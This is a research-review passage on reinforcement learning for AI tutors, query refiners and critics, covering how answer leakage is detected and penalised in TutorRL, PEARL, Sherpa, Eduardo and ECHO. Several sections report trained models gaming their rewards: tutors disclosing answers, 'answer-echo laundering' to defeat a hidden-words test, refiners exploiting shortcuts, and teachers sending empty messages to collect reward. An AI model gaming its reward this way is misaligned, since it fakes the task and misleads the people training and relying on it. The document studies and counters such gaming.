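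In this June 2026 audit, no more than 5% of teacher messages leaked. The rate was lowest when the teacher had no access to the answer or solution, and access made the most difference for smaller teachers. TutorRL's untrained tutor had a much higher rate, 29.3%, but that figure counts conversations instead of messages. A tutor that sends eight messages, each with an independent 5% chance of a leak, would leak in about a third of its conversations.

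Even a low leak rate per message could therefore affect the results. Cupiał and colleagues allowed up to ten attempts, with feedback after each of the first nine failures. If 5% of messages leaked the answer, 37% of the longest conversations would contain a leak. When Gemma 4 teachers could see the answers to the language puzzles, students solved 46.3% within ten attempts, up from 19.5%. Leaks might explain part of that increase, but so could better diagnosis of the students' mistakes. Access to the answer helped much less on the mathematics problems, where a disclosed answer would have been just as useful.

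Keyword search takes less compute and gives the same result every time, but it finds only exact text. In the example about multiples of 3, a search for "4950" would find the stated sum once the program removed the comma, but it would miss "33 × 150" and an answer written in words. Short answers also cause false alarms. If the answer is 3, nearly any message about the problem will contain it.

Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, used keywords to detect when a model referred to privileged information in its own messages. This is a different kind of leakage, because no student was receiving an answer. They trained a single model to work both with and without the privileged information on tasks such as customer service and travel planning. The information came from a stronger model's successful attempts, for example a list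 of the tools it had called.

Their program searched for ten words and phrases, including "secret", "hint" and "privileged information", and subtracted 0.1 from the reward for each occurrence. In the February 2026 results, the share of attempts containing one of these terms rose during training with every type of privileged information. The penalty lowered that share only modestly and had no visible effect on task performance. The terms didn't become more common when the model worked without the privileged information.

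It makes sense that the penalty didn't affect performance, since using the word "hint" doesn't help a model with tasks like booking a flight. Reinforcement learning makes all the tokens in a successful attempt more likely, including useless ones, which may be why the mentions increased. In TutorRL, by contrast, the leaks themselves raised the reward. A keyword penalty also doesn't stop a model from following a list of tools without mentioning it. Penaloza and colleagues wanted their model to use the list, but stopping a teacher from passing on a solution would require a different detector.

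Another approach is to measure how much more predictable a message makes the answer. A language model that reads a message containing the answer will assign that answer a much higher probability. This requires only one pass through a model with accessible token probabilities, and it can detect an answer expressed in different words. Cetin and colleagues' KL term also uses token probabilities, but it penalises surprising text in the explanation.

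### A query refiner that pays for leaks

Zhou, Cheng and colleagues used this approach to train an advisor that rewrites problems (*One Refiner to Unlock Them All*, April 2026). Their refiner, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, reads the original problem $x$ and writes a clearer version $x'$. A frozen solver model then answers $x'$. The refiner never sees the reference answer $y^*$, but it can work out an answer itself and include it in the rewrite.

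To detect this, a judge model computes the answer's perplexity, which measures how unexpected the answer is. For an answer of $L$ tokens after a problem $q$,

$$\mathrm{PPL}(y^* \mid q) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{L}\log P(y^* \mid q)\right).$$

A perplexity of 10 means that the judge gives the answer's tokens a probability of 10% on average, using the geometric mean. The reward is

$$R = [\text{right answer}] - \lambda\left[\frac{\mathrm{PPL}(y^* \mid x)}{\mathrm{PPL}(y^* \mid x')} > \tau\right],$$

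where each bracket is again 1 if true and 0 if false. The refiner pays the penalty $\lambda$ when its rewrite makes the answer's perplexity fall by more than a factor of $\tau$. (The program adds a small constant to the denominator.)

The problem about multiples of 3 can illustrate this with invented numbers. The original perplexity is 10, $\tau = 2$ and $\lambda = 0.5$.

| Rewritten problem | New perplexity | Ratio | Solver's success | Expected reward |
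|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for the sum of an evenly spaced series | 6.25 | 1.6 | 70% | 0.70 |
| Asks for 33 × 150 | 2.5 | 4 | 95% | 0.45 |
| States that the sum is 4,950 | 1.25 | 8 | 98% | 0.48 |

With the penalty, the rewrite that describes the series earns the highest reward, instead of the one that states the answer. The penalty weight has to be large enough, since at $\lambda = 0.2$ stating the answer would still earn 0.78.

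The judge estimates the answer's probability after reading the problem but before any reasoning. A clearer problem can therefore help a solver that reasons step by step without making the answer much easier for the judge to guess. This lets the penalty distinguish help from disclosure, though imperfectly, since a good rewrite of an easy problem might make the answer obvious and trigger the penalty.

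The test is also weak when the answer was already easy to guess. Perplexity can't fall below 1, so the ratio can't exceed the original perplexity. For a question with four equally likely options, the original perplexity is about 4, so if $\tau$ were 5, the refiner could state the right option every time without a penalty. Stating a wrong answer never triggers the penalty either, but if the solver copies it, the refiner loses the reward for a right answer.

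In practice, the penalty still allows a lot of help. In one of Zhou and colleagues' own examples, the refiner turned the multiples problem into a request to sum the series from 102 to 198 in steps of 3. It also turned a question about vertical asymptotes into one about where a denominator equals zero. Both rewrites do part of the reasoning, and the second gives the decisive step. This suits the refiner's purpose, which is to help the solver get the right answer, though a teacher might object.

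Before reinforcement learning, the refiner learned from 6,144 rewrites by DeepSeek-R1, which the researchers checked and edited. It then trained with GRPO on 2,048 problems, with three small Qwen3 models as solvers. If every rewrite of a problem failed, the program moved that problem to a stronger solver. If every rewrite succeeded, it moved the problem to a weaker one. This keeps the rewards in a group from all being equal, but it could also strengthen the incentive to leak answers. If a refiner stated correct answers, it would succeed every time, and the program would move its problems to weaker solvers, which benefit most from copying.

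The refiner also helped models it had never trained with. Average accuracy over seven benchmarks rose by 7.2 points for the smallest solver, Qwen3-0.6B, and by 1.7 to 5.5 points for the eight others in the main comparison. The next table shows how much the penalty contributed, in percent accuracy.

| Solver and test | No refiner | Full method | Without leak penalty | Without changing solvers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
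| Qwen3-0.6B, MATH-500 | 49.05 | 54.40 | 53.78 | 52.12 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM-Plus | 45.28 | 61.57 | 59.42 | 54.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 46.12 | 54.00 | 53.28 | 48.15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM-Plus | 67.24 | 71.76 | 70.05 | 68.32 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MATH-500 | 76.68 | 83.00 | 81.15 | 78.40 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, GSM-Plus | 81.75 | 85.43 | 83.82 | 82.95 |

The penalty added between 0.6 and 2.2 points. In every row, changing solvers made a larger difference. The smallest gains on MATH-500 were only three or four problems out of 500, but all six comparisons showed a gain. Without the penalty, validation accuracy rose quickly early in training and later fell. Zhou and colleagues attribute the fall to the refiner exploiting shortcuts.

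One possible reason that preventing disclosure improved accuracy is that the refiner has to work out any answer itself, and on unfamiliar problems that answer may be wrong. A strong solver that trusts it could do worse than it would have done alone. The results are consistent with this explanation but don't directly confirm that leaks caused the difference, because the table reports accuracy and not how often the refiner disclosed an answer.

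### PEARL's eight teaching criteria

TutorRL reduces the quality of a conversation to one yes-or-no verdict. In May 2026, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PEARL*, replaced this with scores for eight criteria:

- accuracy
- control of answer leakage
- completeness
- management of the student's cognitive load
- Socratic guidance, or leading the student with questions
- metacognition, or helping the student reflect on its own thinking
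- adapting to the student
- emotional support

A judge model scores the whole conversation after reading the problem, the reference solution and a description of the student's knowledge. The simulated student tracks which of the necessary ideas it has mastered and has five adjustable traits, including perseverance and attention. It first chooses an action, such as asking for help or making a mistake, and then writes a reply to match. This gives the tutor a wider range of students than TutorRL's single model. But the reward comes entirely from the judge, and no test measures whether the student can solve the problem afterwards.

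That removes the original reason to disclose the answer, though other parts of the reward could restore it. PEARL sets all eight scores to zero if the tutoring is incomplete, and applies a small penalty for taking more turns than the shortest complete conversation in the group. If a student is still stuck near the end, stating the answer may lower only the leakage score, while leaving the problem unfinished sets every score to zero. This is true only if the judge accepts a conversation that ends in disclosure as complete.

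Combining the scores raises another difficulty. Chang and colleagues compute a separate GRPO-style advantage for each criterion and then average the eight. They do this so that criteria with widely varying scores don't dominate the others. But it also means that a small difference on one criterion can count as much as a large difference on another. Suppose a group contains two conversations with these scores, and they tie on the other five criteria:

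| Criterion | Tutor states the answer | Tutor guides the student |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage control | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Completeness | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Cognitive load | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Total | 1.9 | 2.3 |

If the program added the scores before computing advantages, the guiding conversation would rank higher. With separate advantages, the disclosing conversation ranks higher because it gets −1 for leakage and +1 for each of the other two scores. A large enough weight on leakage would prevent this. PEARL's formula allows different weights, but they are equal by default.

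Leakage control improved substantially in the experiments anyway. Chang and colleagues first trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on tutoring conversations written by DeepSeek-V3.2, then applied reinforcement learning with GSPO, a relative of GRPO. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the finished tutors on eight criteria. The table shows three of those scores and the overall average.

| Tutor | Leakage control | Socratic guidance | Metacognition | Average of all eight |
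|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3-30B | 41.1 | 73.1 | 37.0 | 69.1 |
| PEARL | 76.5 | 77.3 | 82.6 | 84.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 61.6 | 84.3 | 45.1 | 78.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.6 | 85.5 | 80.6 | 85.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.4 | 95.4 | 57.8 | 90.4 |

GPT-5.1 scored 94.1 for accuracy but only 51.6 for leakage control, so a model can be accurate and still give away answers. PEARL scored higher on leakage control than DeepSeek-V3.2, whose conversations it had imitated, which suggests that reinforcement learning contributed to the gain. Gemini 3 Flash's lead is less certain, because a judge from the same family may favour its style.

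PEARL's leakage score isn't directly comparable with TutorRL's leak rate, because PEARL grades how well the tutor avoids disclosing the answer, while TutorRL counts the conversations in which disclosure occurs. PEARL's score also can't show whether its students learn more. A high teaching score doesn't guarantee a large learning gain. In TutorRL's comparison, LearnLM had the highest teaching score but raised the student's solve rate by only 4.3 points.

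## Blocking disclosed answers and changing the test

TutorRL lets the teacher gain reward by disclosing the answer but penalizes it for doing so. The result therefore depends on the size of the penalty and the accuracy of the judge. Two projects from October 2026 try to remove that gain instead. Sherpa blocks messages that contain the answer before they reach the student. Eduardo lets the student read them, but then tests the student on a different problem with the teacher's words hidden.

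### How Sherpa blocks a message

In Sherpa, the teacher has up to ten turns to help a student with a problem from MATH. Xu and colleagues removed problems that the teacher couldn't solve or that the student already could, which left 759 for training and 528 for testing. During training, the program skips a problem if the teacher's three private attempts all fail. The teacher therefore always has a correct answer it could leak.

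Every message has to pass two gates, and a judge model decides on both. The guidance gate checks whether the message contains the final answer, either directly or as arithmetic that works out to it. The adaptive gate checks whether the message suits the student's preference, which the teacher doesn't know at the start. There are six preferences:

- attempt diagnosis: say what is right or wrong in the student's latest attempt, and why
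- causal justification: explain why a step is valid
- subgoal decomposition: name the current subgoal and how it helps with the whole problem
- step demonstration: carry out exactly one new step, then stop
- independent verification: check a result by another method
- contrastive comparison: compare two plausible choices for the same step

A seventh type of student has no preference. The teacher trained with that type and with the types that want diagnosis, subgoals or comparisons. The other three types appeared only in testing.

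If a message fails either gate, the program sends the teacher a scripted complaint, such as a request for the step-by-step plan. The complaint stays in the teacher's context so that the teacher can change its approach, but neither the message nor the complaint enters the student model's context.

Prompting a student model to have a preference didn't work. When the teaching didn't match the preference, these students gave the required complaint and nothing else in 28.9% of replies, compared with 76.9% for the gated students. The prompted students usually complained and then kept solving the problem, so a teacher could have helped them without adapting.

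Xu and colleagues kept the guidance gate narrow because they worried that a broad judgement of leakage would penalise useful worked steps. In the earlier problem about multiples of 3, the gate would block "33 × 150". But it should pass "There are 33 of them and their average is 150, so multiply those numbers", since neither number is the answer and the message contains no complete calculation. Like a keyword search, the gate can block harmless messages when the answer is a small number.

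### What a blocked turn earns

After the dialogue, the student attempts the same problem eight times with the accepted messages in view, and the program compares its success rate with eight unaided attempts. Call the improvement from dialogue $i$ $R_i$. Let $m_{i,t}$ be 1 if the teacher's message at turn $t$ passes both gates and 0 if it doesn't. The return for that turn is

$$U_{i,t} = m_{i,t} R_i.$$

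The program then compares each turn with the same turn in the other dialogues about that problem:

$$\tilde{A}_{i,t} = U_{i,t} - \operatorname{avg}_{j \neq i} U_{j,t}.$$

It divides the result by the standard deviation of the batch and adds a fixed penalty for malformed or repeated messages.

Blocking a message sets its return to zero, which works as a mild penalty whenever the alternatives help the student. Suppose four dialogues reach their second turn. Three of the messages pass, and those dialogues improve the student's success by 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The fourth message fails a gate, so its return is 0. Subtracting the others' average of 0.4 gives it an advantage of −0.4 before scaling, and the update makes it less likely. If the three accepted dialogues had each lowered the student's success by 0.1, the blocked message's advantage would have been +0.1.

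It also makes the student's unaided score matter. With a frozen student that score normally cancels out, but here subtracting it lowers only the returns of accepted turns. If the student in the example succeeded 30% of the time alone, the blocked message would get −0.4 with the subtraction and −0.7 without it.

Zeroing the returns mainly saved computation. Xu and colleagues trained another teacher for 500 updates, keeping the gates but giving every turn, blocked or not, the dialogue's full reward. Its students scored 58.6%, compared with 59.5% under the masked return. The mask shortened the average training dialogue from 8.1 turns to 5.0 and cut generated tokens by 38%.

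### What Sherpa's students gained

The student solved 36% of the test problems without tutoring. The table gives its accuracy after tutoring, in percent. Every teacher except Gemini is a Qwen3-8B model.

| Teacher | No preference | Four types used in training | Three unseen types | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 53.2 | 49.1 | 47.9 | 48.6 |
| Trained with TutorRL's method | 63.0 | 55.4 | 49.1 | 52.7 |
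| Sherpa, no-preference student only | 63.1 | 54.8 | 48.3 | 52.0 |
| Sherpa, four student types | 76.2 | 72.0 | 65.1 | 69.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 78.1 | 75.0 | 63.4 | 70.1 |

Three training runs of the full method averaged 68.9%, with a standard deviation of two points. The teacher also helped student models it had not encountered in training. Llama-3.1-8B reached 53.5% accuracy after tutoring by the Sherpa teacher, compared with 37.5% after tutoring by the untrained one. A 1-billion-parameter Gemma model reached 21.7%, compared with 14.3%.

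Training with varied students helped even the student with no preference. Messages to that student only have to pass the guidance gate, and the trained and untrained teachers passed it about equally often (82.5% and 83.0%), so the trained teacher's messages must have been more useful. One accepted message from the trained teacher raised the student's success by 28.1 points, while one from the untrained teacher lowered it by 0.7 points.

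With an effect that large, the message may have contained much of the solution. The guidance gate blocks only the final answer, and one result suggests that the teacher learned to reveal much of the rest. Students who want a step demonstration reject any message that covers more than one step. They accepted 25.7% of the untrained teacher's messages but only 21.3% of the trained teacher's, and they ended with the lowest accuracy of any student type, 51.8%. Longer worked solutions would explain both the large gains for other students and the poor result for these. Running a broader leakage judge, like TutorRL's, on the accepted messages would test this.

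Xu and colleagues also scored the teachers with *MathTutorBench* (2025), which includes a reward model trained to tell expert teachers' replies from novices'. The teaching score is the percentage of replies that this model scores above a human teacher's, averaged over four tasks. Their teacher's score rose from 52.5% to 79.2%, compared with 63.2% for TutorRL's method and 72.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. However, its score for finding the first mistake in a student's solution fell from 37.1% to 30.3%.

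Human teachers also preferred the trained model. Ninety-six high school teachers made 960 comparisons between single replies from the trained and untrained models. They chose the trained model 728 times and the untrained one 187 times, which is 79.6% for the trained model with the 45 ties excluded and 75.8% with them included. A model had added a sentence to each student message that openly requested a particular kind of help, so the study tested whether the teacher model could meet a request, not whether it could discover a hidden preference. The study also did not measure whether anyone learned from the replies.

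### Adding a penalty to Sherpa

The teacher already loses a turn when it is blocked. Xu and colleagues tested whether adding an explicit penalty for failing either gate would work better than blocking alone. All figures are percentages.

| Penalty | Teaching score | Student accuracy, all types | Student accuracy, unseen types |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2 | 69.0 | 65.1 |
| 0.25 | 70.6 | 69.1 | 64.2 |
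| 0.5 | 66.0 | 57.5 | 51.8 |

The smaller penalty lowered the teaching score by almost nine points but left the simulated students' accuracy unchanged. The larger penalty lowered both. Xu and colleagues conclude that penalties based on fixed criteria harm generalisation, and that training on student improvement lets broader teaching skills develop.

The penalty covered both gates, so the drop in the teaching score could also come entirely from penalising mismatched preferences rather than disclosure. A teacher without information about a student's preferences may have to send a message that fails and use the complaint to work out what to do. Penalising failed messages discourages that search. Xu and colleagues also repeated only the version without a penalty, and compared those runs on student accuracy, so it's hard to judge how much the teaching score varies between runs.

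### Eduardo's post-test

Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, changed the test. They took problems from Big-Math, the collection TutorRL used, and had Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite each with new numbers or a new story but the same solution structure. Gemini then solved each variant in a fresh context, and the researchers kept the variant only if the two answers matched. They also rejected variants that were too easy or differed too much in difficulty from the original, which left 8,671 pairs of originals and variants.

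The teacher, which doesn't see the reference answer, discusses the original problem with a frozen Llama-3.1-8B student for at most 22 turns. For the post-test, the program replaces each of the teacher's messages with "(hidden)" and keeps the student's, so anything useful from the conversation has to be in the student's own words. The student then attempts the variant 16 times with the edited conversation in its context.

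The variants can still be very close to the originals. In one pair, the student has to find the sum of the prime factors of 85,085 and then of 34,034. The answers are 53 and 50, but the numbers share four of their five prime factors, so a student that had written down the first factorisation could reuse most of it.

Let $\Delta$ be the student's improvement on the variant. Eduardo measures it as the normalised gain when the student does better after the dialogue, and as the plain difference in success rates when it doesn't, which avoids extreme negative values. The reward is

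$$R = \begin{cases} \gamma\,\Delta & \text{if both gates pass and } \Delta > 0, \\ \Delta & \text{if both gates pass and } \Delta \le 0, \\ -0.2 & \text{if either gate fails.} \end{cases}$$

The factor $\gamma$, which is between 0 and 1, discourages long messages. It stays at 1 as long as the teacher writes no more than 150 visible tokens and 512 private reasoning tokens per turn. If every message were 300 tokens long, $\gamma$ would fall to 0.5.

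For example, a student might solve the variant in 4 of 16 attempts before the dialogue and 10 of 16 afterwards. Its success rate rises by 37.5 percentage points out of a possible 75, so $\Delta$ is 0.5. The reward is 0.5 if the messages were short, 0.25 if they were all 300 tokens long, and −0.2 if the conversation failed a gate.

Both of Eduardo's gates judge the whole conversation after it ends, whereas a gate in Sherpa acts on one message before the student reads it. One of Eduardo's gates fails the teacher for giving away the solution. This includes stating the answer before the student does, naming the key method before the student has tried anything, or leaving the student only arithmetic. Phrasing the key step as a question still counts as giving away the solution.

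The other gate rejects mathematical errors by the teacher, student mistakes that the teacher never addresses, and requests for the student to repeat what the teacher has said. The last rule closes a loophole in the hidden-words test. During development, Macina and colleagues saw teachers state the answer and ask the student to say it back, which put the answer in the text that the student would still have at the test. They called this "answer-echo laundering".

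### Removing one part of Eduardo at a time

Macina and colleagues trained four versions of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 teacher and evaluated each on 494 held-out problems. For every version, simulated gain is the average $\Delta$ on the new problem with the teacher's words hidden. Leakage is the percentage of conversations in which the teacher gave away the solution, according to a separate judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The last two columns show how often MathTutorBench's reward model scored the teacher model's reply higher than the human teacher's, using human tutoring conversations from the MathDial and Eedi datasets.

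| Training | Simulated gain | Leakage (%) | MathDial wins (%) | Eedi wins (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.25 | 31 | 78.0 | 72.4 |
| Without gates | 0.23 | 61 | 65.0 | 74.0 |
| Without hidden words | 0.24 | 13 | 65.0 | 59.0 |
| Without a new test problem | 0.23 | 47 | 56.0 | 65.0 |

The most important result is that the first column barely changes. Removing the gates doubled the leakage rate, but the student's gain stayed within 0.02 of the full method's. Each estimate has a margin of error of about 0.04, so small differences could exist, but the reward gave the teacher almost no incentive to stop disclosing answers. Macina and colleagues conclude that a behaviour that does not reduce the reward persists through training, even when it no longer increases it.

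The gates didn't reduce the gain either. TutorRL's gain was much smaller with its hard penalty than with its ordinary penalty, probably because disclosure helped the student pass TutorRL's test. In Eduardo, disclosure contributed little to the gain, and the same kind of penalty barely reduced it.

The new test problem also seems to affect leakage. When both gates were active but the test was still the original problem, the teacher leaked in 47% of conversations. On that test, disclosing the answer can still earn reward if the student writes it in one of its own turns, and the judge won't catch every case.

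The 13% leakage rate for the version that doesn't hide the teacher's words is misleading. In that version, 26.9% of the teacher's turns reached the student empty, and so couldn't leak anything, because the teacher used up its token limit on private reasoning. Another problem is that 39.7% of the conversations ran out of space before they finished. If leaks were equally likely in every visible turn, the empty turns would lower the rate from 31% to about 23%, so they may not explain the whole difference. But this calculation is rough, and the experiment can't show whether hiding the teacher's words raises or lowers leakage.

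Macina and colleagues used one random seed, one model size and one checkpoint for each version. The difference between 31% and 61% is much larger than the uncertainty from the choice of test problems, but another training run could produce different rates. On Eedi, the version without gates scored slightly higher than the full method, contrary to the general pattern.

### The leakage that remains

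The same recipe left a good deal of leakage in most of the larger models too:

| Teacher | Gain before training | Gain after training | Leakage before (%) | Leakage after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.10 | 0.25 | 17* | 31 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.22 | 0.25 | 23* | 25 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.19 | 0.21 | 98* | 32 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.22 | 0.29 | 9 | 9 |

The asterisks mark untrained models that often produced empty or truncated conversations, so those figures are unreliable. Seventy percent of the untrained 4B model's turns were empty, so the apparent rise from 17% to 31% may not be real. Training clearly reduced leakage only in the 14B model. The 27B model rarely leaked even before training, and its final rate is close to those of Gemini 3.1 Pro (5%) and Gemini 3.6 Flash (7%).

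It isn't clear why the gates left so much leakage. As with TutorRL's hard penalty, the teacher learns nothing from a problem if all sixteen conversations about it fail a gate. The training judge, Qwen3.6-27B, may also have missed leaks that Gemini later caught.

These rates can't be compared with TutorRL's. Macina and colleagues found leakage in 93% of conversations with TutorRL's untrained base model, while Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues had reported 29.3% for the same model. The prompts and problems differed, but much of the gap probably comes from Macina and colleagues' broader definition of leakage, which includes naming the method too early.

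### Why a penalty might hurt Sherpa and help Eduardo

Penalties made Sherpa's teacher worse, while Eduardo's teacher needed one to leak less. A likely explanation for this apparent conflict is that disclosure is worth different amounts in the two systems before any penalty applies.

The earlier example, in which a good explanation was worth 0.40 and a disclosed answer 0.78, can illustrate this. Suppose the explanation is worth 0.40 in every system, and disclosure and teaching produce about the same gain on Eduardo's post-test, as its ablation suggests.

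| System | Return for explaining | Return for disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| Same problem, teacher's words in view | 0.40 | 0.78 |
| Sherpa, which blocks the message | 0.40 | 0 |
| Eduardo's test without gates | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Eduardo's test with gates | 0.40 | −0.20 |

Sherpa's teacher already earns less by disclosing answers than by explaining, so a further penalty has little to correct and can mainly distort its other behaviour. In Eduardo without gates, the conversation continues after the student reads a disclosed answer, and the final reward is about the same as it would be otherwise, so only the penalty discourages disclosure.

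Neither project tested this interpretation. The systems also differ in their models, problems, judges and definitions of leakage. Sherpa's penalty covered mismatched preferences, while Eduardo's covered mathematical errors. The evidence on both sides of the disagreement relies heavily on MathTutorBench's reward model, which compares a model's replies with a human teacher's and doesn't measure learning.

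A direct test would use one teacher, one student and one post-test, and independently vary whether the program blocks messages that disclose the answer and whether it penalises the teacher for sending them. This gives four versions, which should all handle mathematical errors and mismatched preferences in the same way, so that the penalty applies only to disclosure. Each version would need several training runs, and an outside judge would have to count every disclosure the teacher attempts, including those the program blocks. If the interpretation is right, the penalty will reduce disclosure substantially when messages are not blocked, but have little further effect when they are. If the penalty lowers teaching quality by the same amount with and without blocking, Xu and colleagues' broader objection to fixed criteria is more likely to be correct.

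A smaller first step would be to retrain Sherpa with a penalty on the guidance gate alone. If the teaching score stayed near 79%, the harm in the original experiment probably came from penalising mismatched preferences.

### What the post-tests leave out

Sherpa tests the student on the problem it has just discussed, and Eduardo's results suggest how much that can overstate learning. Macina and colleagues measured gains on both the original problem and a variant that changed the numbers or the story but kept the method of solution. With their 27B teacher, the gain was 0.46 on the original and 0.29 on the variant. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, it was 0.41 and 0.21. The gain was therefore between a third and a half smaller on the variant. In Sherpa, a student could also work out the answer during the dialogue, hear from the teacher that it was right, and repeat it on the test.

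Eduardo's test has the opposite weakness, because it barely separates good teachers from bad ones. Nearly every capable teacher produced a gain between 0.19 and 0.29. The TutorRL teacher and its untrained base model, which gave away the solution in 83% and 93% of conversations, still produced gains of 0.13 and 0.14. Macina and colleagues infer that much of the gain comes from the student's own attempts. During development, they also saw teachers send empty messages and receive the reward for what the student worked out alone. A control in which the teacher only says "go on" would show how much of the gain occurs without teaching.

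For that reason, they base their claims about teaching quality on outside benchmarks. One is TutorMoments, which Zhang, Ross and colleagues introduced in *When Help is Unhelpful* to test whether a tutor knows when to help and when to challenge a student. It replays moments from real tutoring sessions with a simulated student. The next table shows how training changed the mix of moves the 27B teacher made there:

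| Move | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining | 18.5 | 3.9 |
| Supplying answers | 15.5 | 2.2 |
| Asking guiding questions | 23.2 | 41.4 |
| Asking for a justification | 9.0 | 21.8 |
| Affirming the student | 1.7 | 2.0 |

The gates directly discourage the first two moves. No part of the reward is specific to the next two, but both get the student to write down reasoning that it can use on the test. With a plain prompt, the trained teacher scored 0.96 out of 1 for supporting the student's own work, up from 0.60 and higher than any other model in the comparison. But when the prompt included the benchmark's criteria, Claude Opus 4.8 and the Gemini models overtook it in pressing students for rigorous reasoning.

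Prompts for the student to work independently, a useful tutoring move, fell to 0.0%. Good tutors reduce their support as a student improves, a practice called fading, which helps over a series of problems. Each of Eduardo's conversations covers only one problem, so asking the student to work alone uses up a turn and brings no later benefit. Fading might be rewarded if each episode had several related problems and a test after the last one.

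Fading would be difficult to reward directly because the right time for it is hard to specify. *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency* (2026) describes an AI tutor that increases and reduces its support according to what learners do. The tutor reduced support 515 times, but only 282 of those reductions followed an answer to its question. A rule that faded support only after a correct answer would have missed at least 45% of the reductions. The tutor frustrated learners more than one that answered on request, but less than one that withheld structure. Neither Sherpa's reward nor Eduardo's includes a term for frustration.

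A blanket rule against telling students the answer can also block good teaching. Ai2, the research institute that released TutorMoments, criticises benchmarks that always reward one behaviour, such as withholding the answer, whether or not it suits the student at that moment. In about 29% of their moves, the human tutors in TutorMoments told students answers or solved problems jointly with them. Some of that was probably poor teaching, but a post-test and a fixed gate can't distinguish a lazy disclosure from a well-timed one.

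A delayed test would add little with a frozen student, which can't forget, so measuring retention requires human students. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, more than 6,000 middle-school students practised mathematics with or without an AI tutor, then took a test a week later on practised and unpractised material. During practice, students with the tutor progressed more slowly and attempted fewer questions, but answered them more accurately. A reward based on speed or the number of problems solved would have penalised that tutor.

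Results with people can also differ from results in simulation. In the UK trial reported in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), human tutors supervised messages written by LearnLM. Students helped this way answered the first question of the next unit correctly 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% for students helped by human tutors alone. The uncertainty ranges overlap, but the researchers put the probability of a real advantage at 93.6%. In TutorRL's simulation, LearnLM had barely helped the student, so anyone choosing a tutor by its simulated gain would have rejected it. The two results don't contradict each other, because the tests had different students and tasks, and the human supervision may have helped.

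Tests of this kind are rare. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 88 studies of tutoring with language models. Ten measured learning in people, and only one met the review's standard for showing that learning lasted or carried over to new material.

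## Training the overseer and the primary agent together

A frozen primary agent learns nothing from the overseer's help, however good that help is. Co-evolution, which trains both models together, lets the primary agent learn from it, but the overseer then has to advise an agent that keeps changing.

### How a critic's advice goes out of date

ECHO, the method introduced in *No More Stale Feedback* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), updates the critic and the agent together so that the critic does not become stale, giving feedback the agent no longer needs. For example, an agent learning to shop online might at first buy almost anything, and a reminder to read the customer's request would help. Later, it may fail only by choosing the wrong size, but a critic that learned from the early mistakes would keep giving the same reminder.

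They looked for changes in the mistakes a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 agent made as it trained in four simulated environments, WebShop (online shopping), ALFWorld (household tasks described in text), SciWorld (science experiments) and DeepSearch (answering questions by searching). They collected failures from early, middle and late in training, and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a short diagnosis of each. They plotted the diagnoses so that similar ones appeared close together. The main clusters clearly moved between stages in WebShop and DeepSearch, while the stages partly overlapped in ALFWorld and SciWorld. The plot is weak evidence because it doesn't measure how far the clusters moved. Even if the mistakes do change, a good general critic might handle both early and late ones.

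In ECHO, the agent makes an attempt, and the critic reads it along with its score and writes eight critiques. The agent makes a new attempt after each one. GRPO then updates the agent using the new scores and the critic using the improvement in score. The table compares ECHO with GRPO on the agent alone and, as the more direct test, with ECHO when the critic is frozen.

| Agent and training | WebShop | ALFWorld | SciWorld | DeepSearch |
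|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, agent alone | 82.37 | 87.50 | 79.14 | 33.25 |
| Qwen3-4B, frozen critic | 83.60 | 85.75 | 68.58 | 40.25 |
| Qwen3-4B, both trained | 90.03 | 91.25 | 82.88 | 47.25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, agent alone | 83.55 | 89.50 | 81.24 | 42.25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, frozen critic | 84.99 | 92.50 | 72.19 | 42.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, both trained | 89.97 | 93.75 | 85.63 | 46.75 |

Freezing the critic lowered every score, by an average of 8.3 points for the smaller agent (the paper gives 9.25) and 6.0 points for the larger one. In SciWorld, both agents scored about ten points lower with a frozen critic than with no critic.

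This shows that training the critic helps, but not that a frozen critic goes stale. The critic starts as a copy of the agent's original model, so the frozen critic had apparently never learned to write useful critiques. On WebShop it looked strong early in training and fell behind later, which fits staleness. But this might also have happened because an untrained critic can spot crude mistakes but not subtle ones. Training a critic for half of the run and then freezing it would distinguish between the two explanations.

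*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (August 2026) provides better evidence that critics suit particular agents. The researchers trained three critics in the same way, each for a different agent, and used each to help train Qwen3-8B to write. The critic trained for Qwen3-8B raised the model's score on WritingBench, a writing benchmark, by 3.63 points. The critics trained for Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B raised it by 2.75 and 2.29 points, which is about 24% and 37% less. An agent partway through training probably resembles its earlier self more than it resembles a different model, so a critic trained for an earlier version of the agent may lose less of the benefit.

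In ECHO's four environments, a critic also helped little when the agent had barely learned the task. The untrained Qwen3-4B averaged 7.8. Training a critic for the frozen agent with RCO raised the average to 20.2, while training the agent alone with GRPO raised it to 70.6.

### A larger reward for the last few points

The simplest reward for ECHO's critic would be the change in score, $s_r - s_0$, where $s_0$ is the first attempt's score and $s_r$ is the new one's. Li and colleagues object that this gives a rise from 0.90 to 0.95 the same reward as one from 0.10 to 0.15, although the last few points are usually harder to gain. They use

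$$r_c = \ln\frac{1 - s_0 + \eta}{1 - s_r + \eta}$$

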